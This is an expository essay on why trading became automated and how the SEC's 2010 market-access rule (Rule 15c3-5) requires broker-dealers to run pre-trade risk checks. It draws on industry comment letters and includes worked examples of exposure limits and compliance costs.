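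The simplest reason to automate trading was the cost of labor. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) describes how an investor could once hire a floor broker to buy a large block of shares gradually over a day. As markets became electronic, a program could do this more cheaply.

The same arithmetic applies to market making. Suppose a trader approves one order every five seconds and one order in ten leads to a trade. At the 87 cents per trade kept by the firm Menkveld studied, those 72 trades an hour bring in about €63 before the cost of the trader, desk and equipment. A program can send thousands of orders an hour at little extra cost, so even a firm with no faster rivals would probably have preferred the program.

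Smaller price steps made human traders harder to afford. Until 2001, US stock prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread on 100 shares was worth $6.25 to a market maker. After the switch to cents, it could be as little as $1, and a market maker needed many more trades to earn the same amount. The number of shares waiting at the best price also shrank sharply, which made that price change more often.

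Hendershott and colleagues counted the electronic messages (new orders, cancellations and trade reports) for large NYSE stocks. The average rose from about 35 a minute per stock in early 2001 to about 250 a minute at the end of 2005, or one every quarter of a second. Trading also grew, but more slowly, so there was one message for every $1,100 of trading at the end, compared with one for every $7,000 at the start. By then a person watching a single stock could no longer read them all, though few orders in those years were part of a race measured in microseconds.

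The exchanges also automated their own work. The NYSE assigned each stock a market maker, called a specialist, who was responsible for announcing the best prices. Clerks typed the prices in all day and could barely keep up after stocks began trading in cents. If a new order improved the best price and nobody had updated the quote after 30 seconds, a program updated it. In 2003 the exchange introduced autoquote, which published every change automatically, to free clerks and specialists to manage a new kind of quote for very large orders.

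Because autoquote started at different times in different stocks, Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks with and without it and remove the effect of anything that moved the whole market. Six large stocks got it on January 29, 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on May 27. Message traffic rose by about half in the most active stocks, because trading programs could now receive and respond to new prices immediately.

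*Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) reported that spreads narrowed, most clearly in large stocks. To break down this narrowing, the 2007 draft splits an investor's cost of trading into the part the market maker loses when the price moves after the trade and the part the market maker keeps. Suppose an investor buys a share at $10.02 when the midpoint between the best bid and ask prices is $10.01, so the trade costs one cent. If the midpoint is $10.017 five minutes later, the market maker has lost 0.7 cents to the price move and kept 0.3 cents.

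As algorithmic trading increased, the part of the bid-ask spread that market makers lost to price moves fell sharply, and the part they kept rose. The programs were apparently better than people at cancelling stale quotes. Specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell, so other market makers, probably those with algorithms, collected the extra money.

Hendershott and colleagues had instead expected cheap algorithms to compete away market makers' revenue. They suggest that few firms had good algorithms at first, because these took money and time to build. Early users were making more money than before, which is itself a reason to automate. Meanwhile, the specialists were losing business to them. This is the pressure that the reaction-time argument describes, though at that time it operated over seconds.

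The researchers found no clear effect in smaller stocks, most of which received autoquote on the same final day, leaving few stocks for comparison. Menkveld and Zoican (2016), in *Need for Speed?*, argue in theory that a faster exchange lets market makers update their quotes sooner, which narrows the spread, but also makes their quotes more likely to meet snipers, which widens it. The net effect depends on how much news a stock has compared with its ordinary trading.

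The three explanations are hard to separate from the race. Chi-X advertised that it was up to ten times faster than the fastest of Europe's main exchanges, and it earned money by attracting trades from fast market makers. Exchanges built faster systems partly because fast traders wanted them, and these systems made it harder for everyone else to trade by hand. But the NYSE had already automated its quotes to relieve its clerks, and brokers had already replaced floor brokers with programs to save money. The race probably sped up a change that lower costs would have brought anyway, and it made the change much harder to reverse.

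### Where people could stay slow

Investors who planned to hold shares for months faced little pressure to take people out of trading decisions. A pension fund buying 30,000 shares of IBM loses little if its decision takes an afternoon. By 2007 almost every large broker-dealer offered algorithms to split such an order, and Hendershott and colleagues describe how these programs try to match a benchmark such as the day's average price. The fund's manager still decides to buy IBM. She uses the algorithm only for work she used to give to a floor broker, and she does so without competing on speed.

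People also kept a role in large trades between big investors, where finding a counterparty and agreeing on a price mattered more than arriving first. In June 2003 the NYSE activated a new quote for large orders, normally at least 15,000 shares, which investors could trade against electronically at once. Only a handful of large orders used it, because brokers could usually negotiate a better price away from the exchange. The exchange abandoned the quote in July 2005 but kept autoquote.

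Some high-frequency firms also stayed out of the race for first place. Baron and colleagues found that only about half of their 16 firms responded at speeds near the fastest, and the average latency across all the firms stayed at about 25 milliseconds for all five years. When the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection in 2012, only about half of the eligible firms bought it immediately. The slowest tenth of firms took half a second or more to respond, which a very quick person might match, but they still used software. A firm could save money by dropping out of the race, but it had little reason to hire people to approve its orders.

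### The decisions people kept

Even in the fastest firms, people gave up some decisions and kept others. *C++ design patterns for low-latency applications including high-frequency trading* (Bilokon and Gunduz, 2023) describes a typical system as having a data feed, trading strategies, an order manager, risk management and a network. The strategies turn market data into decisions to buy, sell or wait. A program that trades on news, for example, follows criteria its designers wrote in advance.

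| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which markets and strategies to trade | People | Days or months ahead |
| How much the firm may hold or lose | People set the limit, and software applies it | Set in advance, checked during trading |
| Price, size and timing of each order | Software | Microseconds to milliseconds |
| When to cancel a quote | Software | Microseconds to milliseconds |
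| When to shut down a faulty program | People, sometimes with an automatic trigger | Seconds to minutes |

The race rewards speed only between a market event and the arrival of an order, so it put no pressure on the choice of strategy. A firm can spend a month deciding whether to trade Dutch stocks and still be the fastest in them. The need for fast reactions therefore explains why a person could not approve each order in a race, but firms were still free to choose what their software could do.

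Shutting down a program is different, because a person's delay lets more unintended trades through. The trader in Menkveld's study took part in 43.7 million trades on Chi-X over about 14 months, or roughly five a second during trading hours. If its software had failed and someone had taken a minute to notice and stop it, about 300 more trades would have gone through. Knight's unintended trading lasted about 45 minutes. A firm can program an automatic stop without losing races, provided the stop does not slow down ordinary orders.

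People still set trading limits, but competition affected that decision. Setting a limit takes no time during trading, while checking each order against it adds to the firm's latency. In races that firms won by 5 to 10 microseconds, a check that took a few microseconds could decide the winner. A trader with fewer checks therefore had an advantage over one whose broker inspected every order.

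## Why did some brokers let customers trade without checks?

Some brokers let orders through unchecked largely because their fastest customers wanted it. Orders that bypassed the broker's computers reached the exchange sooner, but they also bypassed the broker's checks. Lime Brokerage (2009), a broker that served high-speed traders, told the SEC that this arrangement, called sponsored access, appealed mainly to traders using high-frequency strategies. The broker was still responsible for every order sent under its identifier, so one customer's faulty program could ruin it.

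### The price of a check

When the SEC adopted the ban in November 2010, Lime Brokerage (2010) advertised a full set of pre-trade controls that added less than 10 microseconds to each order. That is close to the typical winning margin in the London races. Even a fast check might therefore make a customer lose many races, though the two figures come from different markets and years.

Customers had other reasons to use a large broker's identifier. According to Lime's comment letter (2010), on March 25, 2010 Nasdaq paid a rebate of $0.00295 a share to members whose waiting orders supplied more than 95 million shares a day, and $0.00200 to those supplying fewer than 20 million. A firm supplying 10 million shares a day would have earned $20,000 on its own and up to $29,500 under a big broker's identifier, before the broker took its cut. Sponsored access could also save the cost of an exchange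 membership and help a customer keep its strategy confidential. These savings don't explain why a firm would want to trade without checks, since a broker can collect the same rebate on orders it has inspected.

### Two brokers and one pool of customers

In this example with invented numbers, two brokers compete for fast customers who pay $10 million a year in fees. If both brokers check orders, or neither does, they split the fees equally. If only one checks, it gets $2 million and its rival gets $8 million. Unchecked orders occasionally go badly wrong, at an average cost of 80 cents per dollar of fees. The broker pays 20 cents of that and other people pay 60. The checks cost nothing to run.

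| | Broker B checks | Broker B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker A checks** | A earns $5.0m, B earns $5.0m, others lose nothing | A earns $2.0m, B earns $6.4m, others lose $4.8m |
| **Broker A does not check** | A earns $6.4m, B earns $2.0m, others lose $4.8m | A earns $4.0m, B earns $4.0m, others lose $6.0m |

Broker A earns more by not checking, whatever Broker B does. If B checks, A earns $6.4 million without checks and $5 million with them. If B does not check, A earns $4 million without checks and $2 million with them. Broker B faces the same choice, so both drop their checks and earn $4 million each, although they would have earned $5 million each if both had kept them. The same prisoner's dilemma kept trading firms paying for speed, but here outsiders also lose $6 million.

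Whether brokers check depends on who pays for mistakes. If each broker had to cover the full 80 cents, a broker that dropped its checks while its rival kept them would earn only $1.6 million, so both would check. If each covered 50 cents, neither would want to change alone, whether both were checking or both were not. A rule that required both to check could then move them from not checking to checking and leave both better off.

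A broker was legally responsible for its customers' trades, but it could pay only as much as it had, and losses beyond that fell on the firms that traded or settled with it. A burst of bad orders could also move prices against investors who had no claim on anyone. FTEN (2009), a trading-technology company, warned that a catastrophic error could harm both the sponsoring broker and the securities market as a whole. Getco (2010) noted that after an obvious error, traders don't know which trades the exchange will cancel, so they don't know how many shares they own. Some stop trading until they find out, and others hedge positions they may not have.

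Brokers that offered sponsored access disagreed that they were sacrificing safety to win business. Wedbush (2009), which said it had supplied more liquidity on Nasdaq than any other firm every month since June 2006, required its sponsored customers to run their own pre-trade checks. It told the SEC that these customers already had fast, sophisticated risk systems. If sponsored access disappeared, Wedbush argued, many of them would join the exchanges directly and use the same technology without a sponsor's additional review.

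This is a serious defense, because a customer usually loses its own money before its broker loses any. But the customer gains from a lighter check as much as the broker does, and the broker had to take the customer's word that the check existed. Lime objected that a customer's contractual promise to behave is far from supervision. No one has measured how many customers left a broker because of its checks, so the table shows how the pressure would work, and the brokers' letters are the best evidence that they felt it.

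### How much trading went unchecked?

The most quoted estimates came from Aite Group, a research firm. In December 2009, the press reported Aite's estimates that sponsored access accounted for 50 percent of average daily US stock volume and unfiltered access for 38 percent. By these figures, about three-quarters of sponsored trading had no pre-trade checks. The SEC attributed both figures to press reports and gave no count of its own.

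Other estimates were much lower. In its 2010 letter, Lime put unfiltered access at between 10 and 38 percent of trading, taking the low figure from a letter by Fortis, a clearing firm. A Nasdaq executive said in February 2009 that sponsored customers could account for more than 15 percent of Nasdaq's volume. His figure covered only one exchange and included sponsored orders that passed through checks, so it is not directly comparable with the estimates of unfiltered access.

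Estimates also depend on the method of counting. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the share of trades with a sponsored customer on at least one side is larger than the sponsored share of all buying and selling. Regulators could not easily measure either share because sponsored orders carried the broker's identifier. Getco pointed out that regulators would have had to go through brokers' records by hand to tell customers apart. A cautious estimate is that unfiltered access made up at least a tenth of US trading. Its share of orders was probably larger, as Lime suspected, because high-frequency traders cancel most of their orders.

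### Two minutes of bad orders

In its proposal for the rule, the SEC (2010) showed how quickly a faulty program could run up a bill. It assumed that the program repeated the same kind of order 1,000 times a second and that nobody noticed for two minutes:

- 1,000 orders × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders
- 120,000 orders × 300 shares = 36 million shares
- 36 million shares × $20 = $720 million

The SEC credited the rate of 1,000 orders a second to Lime's 2009 letter, but Lime's own example used 100 a second. The two-minute delay matches Lime's minimum estimate of how long a sponsor needed to stop a customer at the time. Nasdaq had no way for a broker's software to cancel a sponsored customer's order, so someone had to log on to a website, find the order and cancel it there. Lime thought five minutes was more realistic.

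| Orders per second | Value of orders after two minutes | Value of orders after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Lime's rate) | $72 million | $180 million |
| 1,000 (the SEC's rate) | $720 million | $1.8 billion |

These amounts are the value of the orders sent, and the loss would usually be much smaller. Many of the orders might never trade. If all $720 million of them did, and the broker then sold the shares at prices 5 percent worse, it would lose $36 million. That could still put a small broker out of business. A pre-trade control would have stopped the program long before the end of the first minute.

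### The errors the SEC cited

On September 30, 2008, erroneous orders from one firm flooded an exchange late in the day, and Google's shares fell by as much as 93 percent. Nasdaq cancelled many trades and corrected Google's closing price and the closing value of the Nasdaq-100 index.

In September 2009, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker that traded through it went far beyond its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the trading day, but the firm did not react in time, and the broker kept trading until the close.

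On January 4, 2010, about two weeks before the SEC released its proposal, erroneous trades sent shares of the chip designer Rambus down about 35 percent. Stock and options exchanges cancelled trades made at the wrong prices.

The SEC also cited a December 2005 case in Japan, in which a trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow anyone to cancel the resulting trade. A control that compared each order with the current price would have blocked the order.

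These cases are a better argument for checking every order than for banning unfiltered access. Mizuho's trader worked for the broker and typed the order by hand. The SEC did not claim that the Google or Rambus orders came from a customer with unfiltered access. Southwest comes closest to supporting a ban, because the broker was responsible for someone else's trading. It also shows that warnings after the trade are not enough if nobody acts on them. None of the four was the market-wide accident that the SEC feared, and the agency said it wanted to act before one happened.

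### The exchanges' own rules

The NYSE and FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had for years sent their members guidance on electronic access. Members had to keep internal controls, but the SEC described the guidance, which recommended good practices, as mostly advisory. Exchange rules generally let a customer trade under a member's identifier if the member took responsibility and the parties signed certain agreements.

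Nasdaq tried to go further. In December 2008 it proposed a stricter version of its access rule, Rule 4611, and in October 2009 it revised the proposal to meet some of the objections in the comment letters. Under the final version, as the SEC described it in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2010), a broker offering direct or sponsored access had to:

- use a system designed to stop customers from exceeding set credit limits;
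- reject orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates;
- receive immediate reports of customers' trades;
- sign contracts with sponsored customers that let the broker or Nasdaq end their access at once if it posed a serious risk.

The Nasdaq rule required controls on every order, but it let a customer or an outside company run them instead of the broker responsible for the orders. The SEC noted that brokers would also have considerable freedom over how strictly to apply the financial controls before a trade. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *SEC Proposes Broad Changes for Broker-Dealers with Direct Access to ATSs* (2010) that the rule still permitted unfiltered access.

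The SEC approved Nasdaq's rule on January 13, 2010, but Nasdaq postponed it until 360 days after the approval. The new date fell in January 2011, two months after the SEC adopted its own rule, so Nasdaq's rule did not restrain brokers in 2010.

An exchange acting alone faced much the same problem as a broker. Wedbush was one of Nasdaq's largest sources of volume, and if only one exchange had imposed strict checks, such a firm's customers might have moved to another. Nasdaq told the SEC that electronic access needed uniform regulation so that traders could not choose between competing exchanges' rules.

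### What firms asked for in 2010

The SEC received 47 letters on its proposal, and nearly all supported its aim. Several firms wanted one rule for everyone, each for its own reason.

Lime wrote that the risk of unsupervised firms trading directly on public markets was too large to ignore. It also stood to gain, because it already sold access with checks and its competitors would now have to add them. But Lime objected to making both brokers check the same order when one traded through another, because the second check would add latency.

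Getco wanted the same obligations to cover all large traders, registered or not. As a member of the NYSE, it already had to follow the regulators' rules for brokers, while some of its rivals traded through sponsors without registering. It also proposed that each trader have its own identifier, which would have made it much easier to measure how common unfiltered access was. Like Lime, it opposed duplicate checks between brokers. The SEC partly met this objection by letting a broker assign certain checks to a customer that was a registered broker-dealer.

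Deutsche Bank agreed that the market needed uniform guidance from the SEC. Wedbush also wanted a uniform check, but one run by the exchanges. It had argued in 2009 that checks at the broker would add considerable latency, and that filtering only sponsored customers' orders would start a "race to the bottom" as firms reorganized to avoid the filters. If the exchange checked every order the same way, nobody would gain speed by skipping the check. The SEC allowed brokers to use exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible for the checks.

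Kathleen Casey, one of the SEC's commissioners, was wary of this enthusiasm. She voted to publish the proposal, but she said that firms asking for a level playing field are in effect admitting that they are losing business and want help from regulators (Jim Hamilton's blog, *With SEC's "Naked Access" Proposal, Microseconds May Cause Major Controversies*, 2010). Her suspicion fits Lime and Getco reasonably well. But based on the two-broker table, we would expect a firm that keeps its checks and loses customers to ask for a rule, so its self-interest does not make its complaint wrong.

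Other critics thought the rule covered too much. The Securities Traders Association of New York supported a ban on unfiltered access but complained that the proposal went well beyond that, and predicted duplicate and costly regulation. The Chicago Board Options Exchange questioned the need to cover other kinds of access. The SEC answered that a broker's own orders could also be wrong or exceed its limits, and that careful brokers already had most of the required controls.

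Some traders expected the rule to create a market with two speeds. Samuel Lek, who ran the broker Lek Securities, supported the proposal but warned that exchange members trading their own money could have an advantage over customers whose orders had to pass through someone else's checks. To remove the reward for skipping checks, he suggested that the SEC limit each trader to one buy order and one sell order a second in each stock, and treat all orders that arrived within the same second as simultaneous. After the SEC adopted the rule, Adam Afshar, head of the automated trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, predicted in Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated* that brokers would trade fast and their customers would trade slower. The rule covers brokers' own orders too, but a broker can build the check into its trading program, while a customer has to send its orders through the broker's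 check.

Woodbine Associates, a research firm, worried instead that the SEC was asking for too little. The proposal left each broker to design its own controls, and Woodbine predicted that brokers that let customers trade without checks would choose minimal ones. It added that a broker often doesn't know the details of a customer's strategy, so it may struggle to tell a deliberate burst of orders from a mistake. Woodbine wanted the SEC to set specific minimum checks for every broker that sponsored customers.

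## What does the SEC market-access rule require?

Rule 15c3-5 lists the kinds of bad orders that a broker-dealer must stop before they reach a market, and each broker chooses its own limits. The SEC did not set the specific minimum checks that Woodbine had asked for. The rule fills about a page of the *Federal Register*, and the SEC (2010) explained what it expected of brokers in the much longer release that adopted the rule.

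### Which firms it covers, and the standard they must meet

Paragraph (a) defines market access so that the rule covers exchange members, brokers that subscribe to alternative trading systems, and some operators of those systems. The SEC added the operators after reading the comment letters, because under its original proposal a hedge fund that subscribed directly to one of these systems could have sent it orders that no broker had checked.

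The rule covers all securities that trade on these venues, including stocks, options, exchange-traded funds and bonds, whether the broker is trading for a customer or for itself. It does not cover the S&P 500 future that firms raced to trade in Chicago, because that future is not a security.

Paragraph (a) also defines "regulatory requirements" as the securities laws and exchange rules that apply when a broker trades on one of these venues. Some firms feared that this phrase would create new duties. The SEC replied that it would not, but that brokers needed systems that could carry out their existing duties in fast automated markets.

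Paragraph (b) requires each of these brokers to set up and maintain controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls, which SEC and FINRA examiners can use to check its compliance.

The "reasonably designed" standard applies to a broker's system, not to the outcome. A broker may still comply if its sensible price check misses one strange order, but a broker without a price check breaks the rule even if nothing goes wrong.

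What counts as reasonable also depends on the broker's customers. Fifty identical orders in one second from an individual investor are almost certainly a mistake, but a high-frequency trader might send them on purpose. The SEC therefore expected brokers to tolerate more repetition from high-frequency traders.

### What the controls must stop

Paragraph (c)(1) covers financial controls, which limit how much a broker can lose. The broker must set in advance a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and reject orders that would push total exposure past either one. It must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to order 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

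Paragraph (c)(2) covers regulatory controls. The broker must:

- block orders that break rules it can only follow before the order goes out, such as trading halts and the duty to find shares to borrow before selling short;
- block orders in securities that the broker or the customer may not trade;
- let only people and accounts it has approved use its trading systems;
- make sure its surveillance staff receive a report of each trade immediately.

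The staff need the reports at once, but they can look for signs of market manipulation later.

A broker could write its pre-trade checks as the short program below. The numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the customer only buys shares. The program runs the checks in sequence and rejects an order at the first one it fails.

1. **Sender:** reject if the broker has not authorized this person or account, under (c)(2)(iii).
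2. **Security:** reject if the customer or broker may not trade this security, or if an exchange has halted trading in it, under (c)(2)(i) and (ii).
3. **Price:** reject if the price is more than 5 percent above or below the current market price, under (c)(1)(ii).
4. **Size:** reject if the order is for more than 10,000 shares, under (c)(1)(ii).
5. **Repeats:** reject if the customer has already sent 20 identical orders in the past second, under (c)(1)(ii).
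6. **Total exposure:** add the value of the shares the customer has bought today, its open orders and this order. Reject if the total is more than $1 million, under (c)(1)(i).
7. Otherwise, accept the order and add it to the customer's open orders.

The rule does not specify a sequence for the checks, so a broker could run them all at once to save time. Real brokers need further checks, such as those for short sales.

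### Three orders

Suppose the customer is a hedge fund that has bought $600,000 of shares today and has $350,000 of buy orders still open. The stock is trading at $10.02, so the price check allows orders priced from about $9.52 to $10.52. The fund sends three orders, one after another.

| Order | Value | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 2,000 shares at $10.02 | $20,040 | Passes checks 1 to 5. Total exposure is $970,040. | Accept |
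| Buy 500 shares at $100.20 | $50,100 | Fails check 3, because the price is ten times too high. | Reject |
| Buy 4,000 shares at $10.02 | $40,080 | Passes checks 1 to 5. Total exposure would be $1,010,120. | Reject |

The order at $100.20 probably has a misplaced decimal point. The order for 4,000 shares is normal, and the program rejects it only because of the fund's earlier orders. The fund can cancel some open orders and send it again, or ask the broker for a higher limit.

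The checks also work together against a faulty program like the one in the SEC's example, which sent 1,000 orders a second, each worth $6,000. If the fund starts the day with no trades or open orders, the repeat check lets through 20 of these orders each second, worth $120,000. After eight seconds, the open orders and trades total $960,000. In the ninth second, the exposure check lets through six more orders, bringing the total to $996,000, and rejects everything after that. Without either check, a two-minute delay would have let through $720 million.

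The repeat check would not catch the orders if the faulty program changed the price or size slightly each time. The exposure check would still stop the program after 166 orders of about the same value, in roughly a sixth of a second.

### Why the limit must count orders that have not traded

Paragraph (c)(1)(i) requires brokers to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds from entering the market, so a check after the trade cannot satisfy it. Once an order has traded, another firm has a claim on the shares or the money, and the broker can only try to limit the loss.

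Goldman Sachs suggested in its comment letter that brokers count only completed trades toward the limit. A broker would block new orders and cancel open ones once the trades exceeded the limit. In the example above, the broker would have accepted the order for 4,000 shares, because the fund would have used only $640,080 of its $1 million limit. The fund could have kept sending orders as long as none of them traded.

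The danger is that many open orders can trade at once. Suppose the fund has $5 million of buy orders waiting in 100 stocks, all priced a little below the market. On a quiet day few of them trade, and the fund stays far below its limit. If the market falls 5 percent in a few minutes, as it did in May 2010, most of them trade at almost the same time. The fund then owes close to $5 million for shares that are losing value, and the broker has to pay if the fund can't. The SEC therefore kept its position that brokers should count each order when it is entered, whether or not it trades.

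This is hard on market makers, who cancel most of their orders. The Securities Traders Association of New York and FTEN wanted brokers to estimate how many open orders were likely to trade. The SEC agreed that brokers could discount open orders in this way if they had a reasonable model, checked its accuracy continually and adjusted it when necessary. The exposure check then becomes:

value of completed trades + d × (value of open orders + value of the new order) ≤ limit

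Here d is the share of orders that the broker expects to trade. A market maker with $20 million of open orders and no completed trades would use $20 million of its limit if d were 1, and $1 million if d were 0.05. The compromise is sensible for ordinary days, but a model based on those days will understate the risk in a market plunge, when far more than 5 percent of the orders might trade.

### Numbers that each broker must choose

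The broker has to choose all the numbers in the example program, including how far an order's price may differ from the market price, how large an order may be, how much repetition to allow and any discount it applies to open orders. It must set each customer's total limit after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and must record its reasons. It must also consider whether some customers need separate limits for particular stocks or industries. The SEC called the required controls a baseline and said that some firms might need more.

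If the SEC had instead written a single limit of $10 million per customer into the rule, it would have been too high for some firms and too low for others. The SEC counted 21 exchange members with total capital of $500,000 or less. If a customer of one of these brokers bought $10 million of shares, the price fell 5 percent and the customer could not pay, the $500,000 loss would wipe out the broker. A large market maker with quotes in thousands of stocks might reach $10 million in the first minutes of ordinary trading.

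Fixed numbers have advantages, and the SEC uses them elsewhere, such as in its cap of 0.3 cents a share on exchange fees. Anyone can see whether an exchange has charged more than that. A fixed limit on orders would also have stopped brokers from attracting customers with looser limits. Under Rule 15c3-5, regulators have to show that a particular limit was unreasonable for a particular firm, and the evidence may appear only after an accident. The rule also leaves brokers uncertain. It requires separate limits by industry or stock only "where appropriate", and Deutsche Bank worried that the SEC might find a firm in violation for not setting them.

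A rule could have combined the two approaches, with minimum checks for everyone and stricter limits that depended on the firm. Woodbine's proposal was close to this. The SEC's baseline lists the checks every broker must have but sets no minimum strictness for any of them.

### Why the broker must hold the controls

Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker with market access. The broker's own staff must be able to watch the controls working in real time, and only the broker may adjust them. This ended the arrangement Wedbush had defended, in which the broker relied on checks run by the customer.

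The SEC objected to brokers relying on customers' technology mainly because customers would be policing themselves. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that customers' technology could be just as effective as anyone else's, and that using it would reduce the risk that a broker's own traders would gain a speed advantage over its customers. The SEC accepted that some customers had good systems, but it still barred brokers from relying on tools that a customer or its affiliate had designed, built or maintained. Customers may add stricter checks of their own.

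A broker can buy its controls from an outside company and keep them on that company's computers, as long as the company is independent of the customer. The broker cannot just take the customer's word that the company is independent. The clearing firm Fortis warned that independent systems could slow orders enough to ruin some options traders' business, but the SEC considered control over the controls more important than those traders' speed.

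Lime, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and several other firms wanted exchanges to do some of the checks. They argued that an exchange was in the best position to block obvious errors and apply its own rules on trading halts and order types, and that it would treat every order the same way. This argument is strongest for price checks, because an exchange already has its own price data and a record of which stocks it has halted.

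The SEC had two main reasons for keeping brokers responsible. A broker must answer for every order under its identifier and bears the immediate financial risk if a customer cannot pay. It is also the firm through which customers reach the market. A broker that failed to control its risks could endanger other firms as well as itself.

Each exchange also sees only the orders sent to it. A customer with a $1 million limit might send $900,000 of orders to each of five exchanges. The customer would be under the limit on each exchange, but its total exposure would be $4.5 million. The SEC let brokers divide the limit, for instance by giving the customer $200,000 on each exchange. But a customer that used its full $200,000 on one exchange and nothing on the others could not use the remaining $800,000 there. A broker that tracks all five exchanges together can let the customer use the whole $1 million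 wherever it wants.

Under the final rule, brokers can use an exchange's tools if they can monitor and adjust them directly. Brokers must test the tools themselves, because the SEC does not accept an exchange's assurance that they work. Exchanges can also add their own checks.

The SEC also expected that a single rule for all brokers would relieve competitive pressure. It knew that some brokers had refused to offer unfiltered access because of the risks, and it thought competition could force them to offer it unless the agency banned it for everyone.

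### Two exceptions

Brokers that route orders for exchanges do not have to run most of the checks. To comply with Rule 611, the order protection rule, an exchange may use one of these brokers to send an order to another venue that has a better price. The order has already passed the checks of the broker that sent it to the exchange. The routing broker may also know nothing about the customer, so it would struggle to apply a credit limit.

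Routing brokers must still check orders for duplicates and for errors in price or size, because their own software could create new mistakes. The exception applies only while the broker does no more than help an exchange comply with Rule 611 or the equivalent plan for options, so it does not cover a router that a broker uses for its own customers' orders, such as Knight's. The exception therefore depends on Rule 611, which the SEC proposed to rescind in 2026.

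The other exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer. Suppose Broker B has 3,000 individual customers and sends all their orders to the exchange through Broker A, in a single combined account. One customer is an executive barred by law from trading her company's shares this month. Broker A sees only that the orders come from Broker B, but Broker B knows who she is and can block her, so the SEC lets Broker A hand this check to Broker B. Broker A can also hand over the duty to watch for manipulation by individual customers if it immediately sends Broker B the trade reports.

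Broker A must investigate whether Broker B can do the job, then sign a written contract and keep reviewing Broker B's work. Broker A cannot hand over the financial checks, and it remains responsible if Broker B fails. The SEC also said that the rule requires only one set of pre-trade checks for each order, even if the order passes through several firms. That answered much of Lime's and Getco's complaint about duplicate checks.

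Paragraph (f) lets the SEC exempt other brokers by a separate order when it finds that this would serve the public interest.

### The chief executive's signature

Limits can go out of date when a broker gains customers or changes its software. Paragraph (e) therefore requires brokers to review their controls regularly, at least once a year, and address any problems promptly. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out the review.

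Several firms wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign instead, or wanted to rely on the annual certification that FINRA required under its Rule 3130. Lek Securities pointed out that a chief executive is unlikely to be an expert in computerized controls and would probably have to hire a consultant. The SEC answered that compliance staff could do most of the work, but it wanted the most senior manager to discuss the controls with those staff and take responsibility. In its guide for small firms, the SEC allowed a broker to put both certifications in one document as long as it met the requirements of both.

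Having to sign the certification may make a chief executive ask harder questions, but a signature cannot by itself detect a faulty program. The SEC assumed that the chief executive would spend only about five hours a year on the task.

### What the SEC expected it to cost

The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to 1,375 brokers: 1,095 exchange members, 200 others that subscribed to alternative trading systems, and 80 operators of those systems. For its cost estimate, it assumed that 5 percent of them would build a control system from scratch and that the rest would upgrade one they already had.

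| First-year cost | Build from scratch | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Number of brokers | 69 | 1,306 |
| Staff time and equipment, per broker | about $270,400 | about $39,500 |
| Legal and compliance work, per broker | $32,200 | $32,200 |
| Total for all these brokers | $20.9 million | $93.6 million |

The first-year total was about $114.4 million. After that, the SEC expected each broker to spend about $82,100 a year, or $112.9 million across the industry. Legal and compliance work made up $34,800 of each broker's annual amount, and more than half of that was for the five hours of the chief executive's time, which the SEC valued at $20,275.

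Several firms thought these figures were far too low. ConvergEx, a brokerage and technology company, said outside vendors would charge more than $1 million a year, and Wedbush said buying suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already complied or nearly did. It added that an outside company could program the changes for many small brokers in two or three days.

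The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If 115 brokers, about one in twelve, had each spent $1 million to comply, their spending alone would have equaled the estimated first-year total.

The total also leaves out costs the SEC described but did not measure. The checks would add latency, and the agency accepted that this could reduce trading and drive some small brokers out of business. It judged that the protection against unfiltered access justified these costs, but it did not put a dollar value on that protection.

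### A late start for the exposure limit

In April and May 2011, three industry groups asked for an extension of the July 14 deadline. They said many brokers did not yet have the credit and capital thresholds that paragraph (c)(1)(i) required, and that these would be complex to build. They also said that brokers in the bond market had generally not used pre-trade controls.

The SEC postponed both parts until November 30, 2011. Two of the groups had asked for that date, and the third had wanted until January 2012. For four and a half months, brokers in the stock market had to run checks 1 to 5 in the example program but not check 6, the limit on total exposure.

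The request for a delay casts doubt on the SEC's cost estimate. If many brokers had no suitable exposure limits five months after the SEC adopted the rule, fewer were close to complying than the agency had assumed. The groups had a reason to stress the difficulty because they wanted the delay, but the SEC accepted that such controls might not be widespread.

### Kill switches and exchange controls

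The market-access rule does not require a kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. A pre-trade check examines each new order but leaves accepted orders in the market, where they can still trade. If a broker finds that a program has been sending bad orders that passed every check, it needs to cancel the ones still waiting. A kill switch does this, but it cannot undo trades that have already happened.

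Several exchanges offered pre-trade controls by 2010, and they have added more since. The NYSE set out its plan for Rule 7.19, which covers these controls, in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2019). Nikolova reported in *NYSE proposes pre-trade risk controls for entering and clearing firms* that, under the plan, both the firm entering orders and the clearing firm that settles its trades could set credit limits on the entering firm's trading on the exchange. They could also authorize the exchange to act if the entering firm went over a limit. In March 2024 the SEC published an NYSE proposal to add more controls (SEC, 2024).

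These tools could catch an order that a broker's own checks had missed. Wedbush had wanted every order to get the same check, but the tools do not provide that because firms decide whether to set the limits. An NYSE limit covers only trading on the NYSE.

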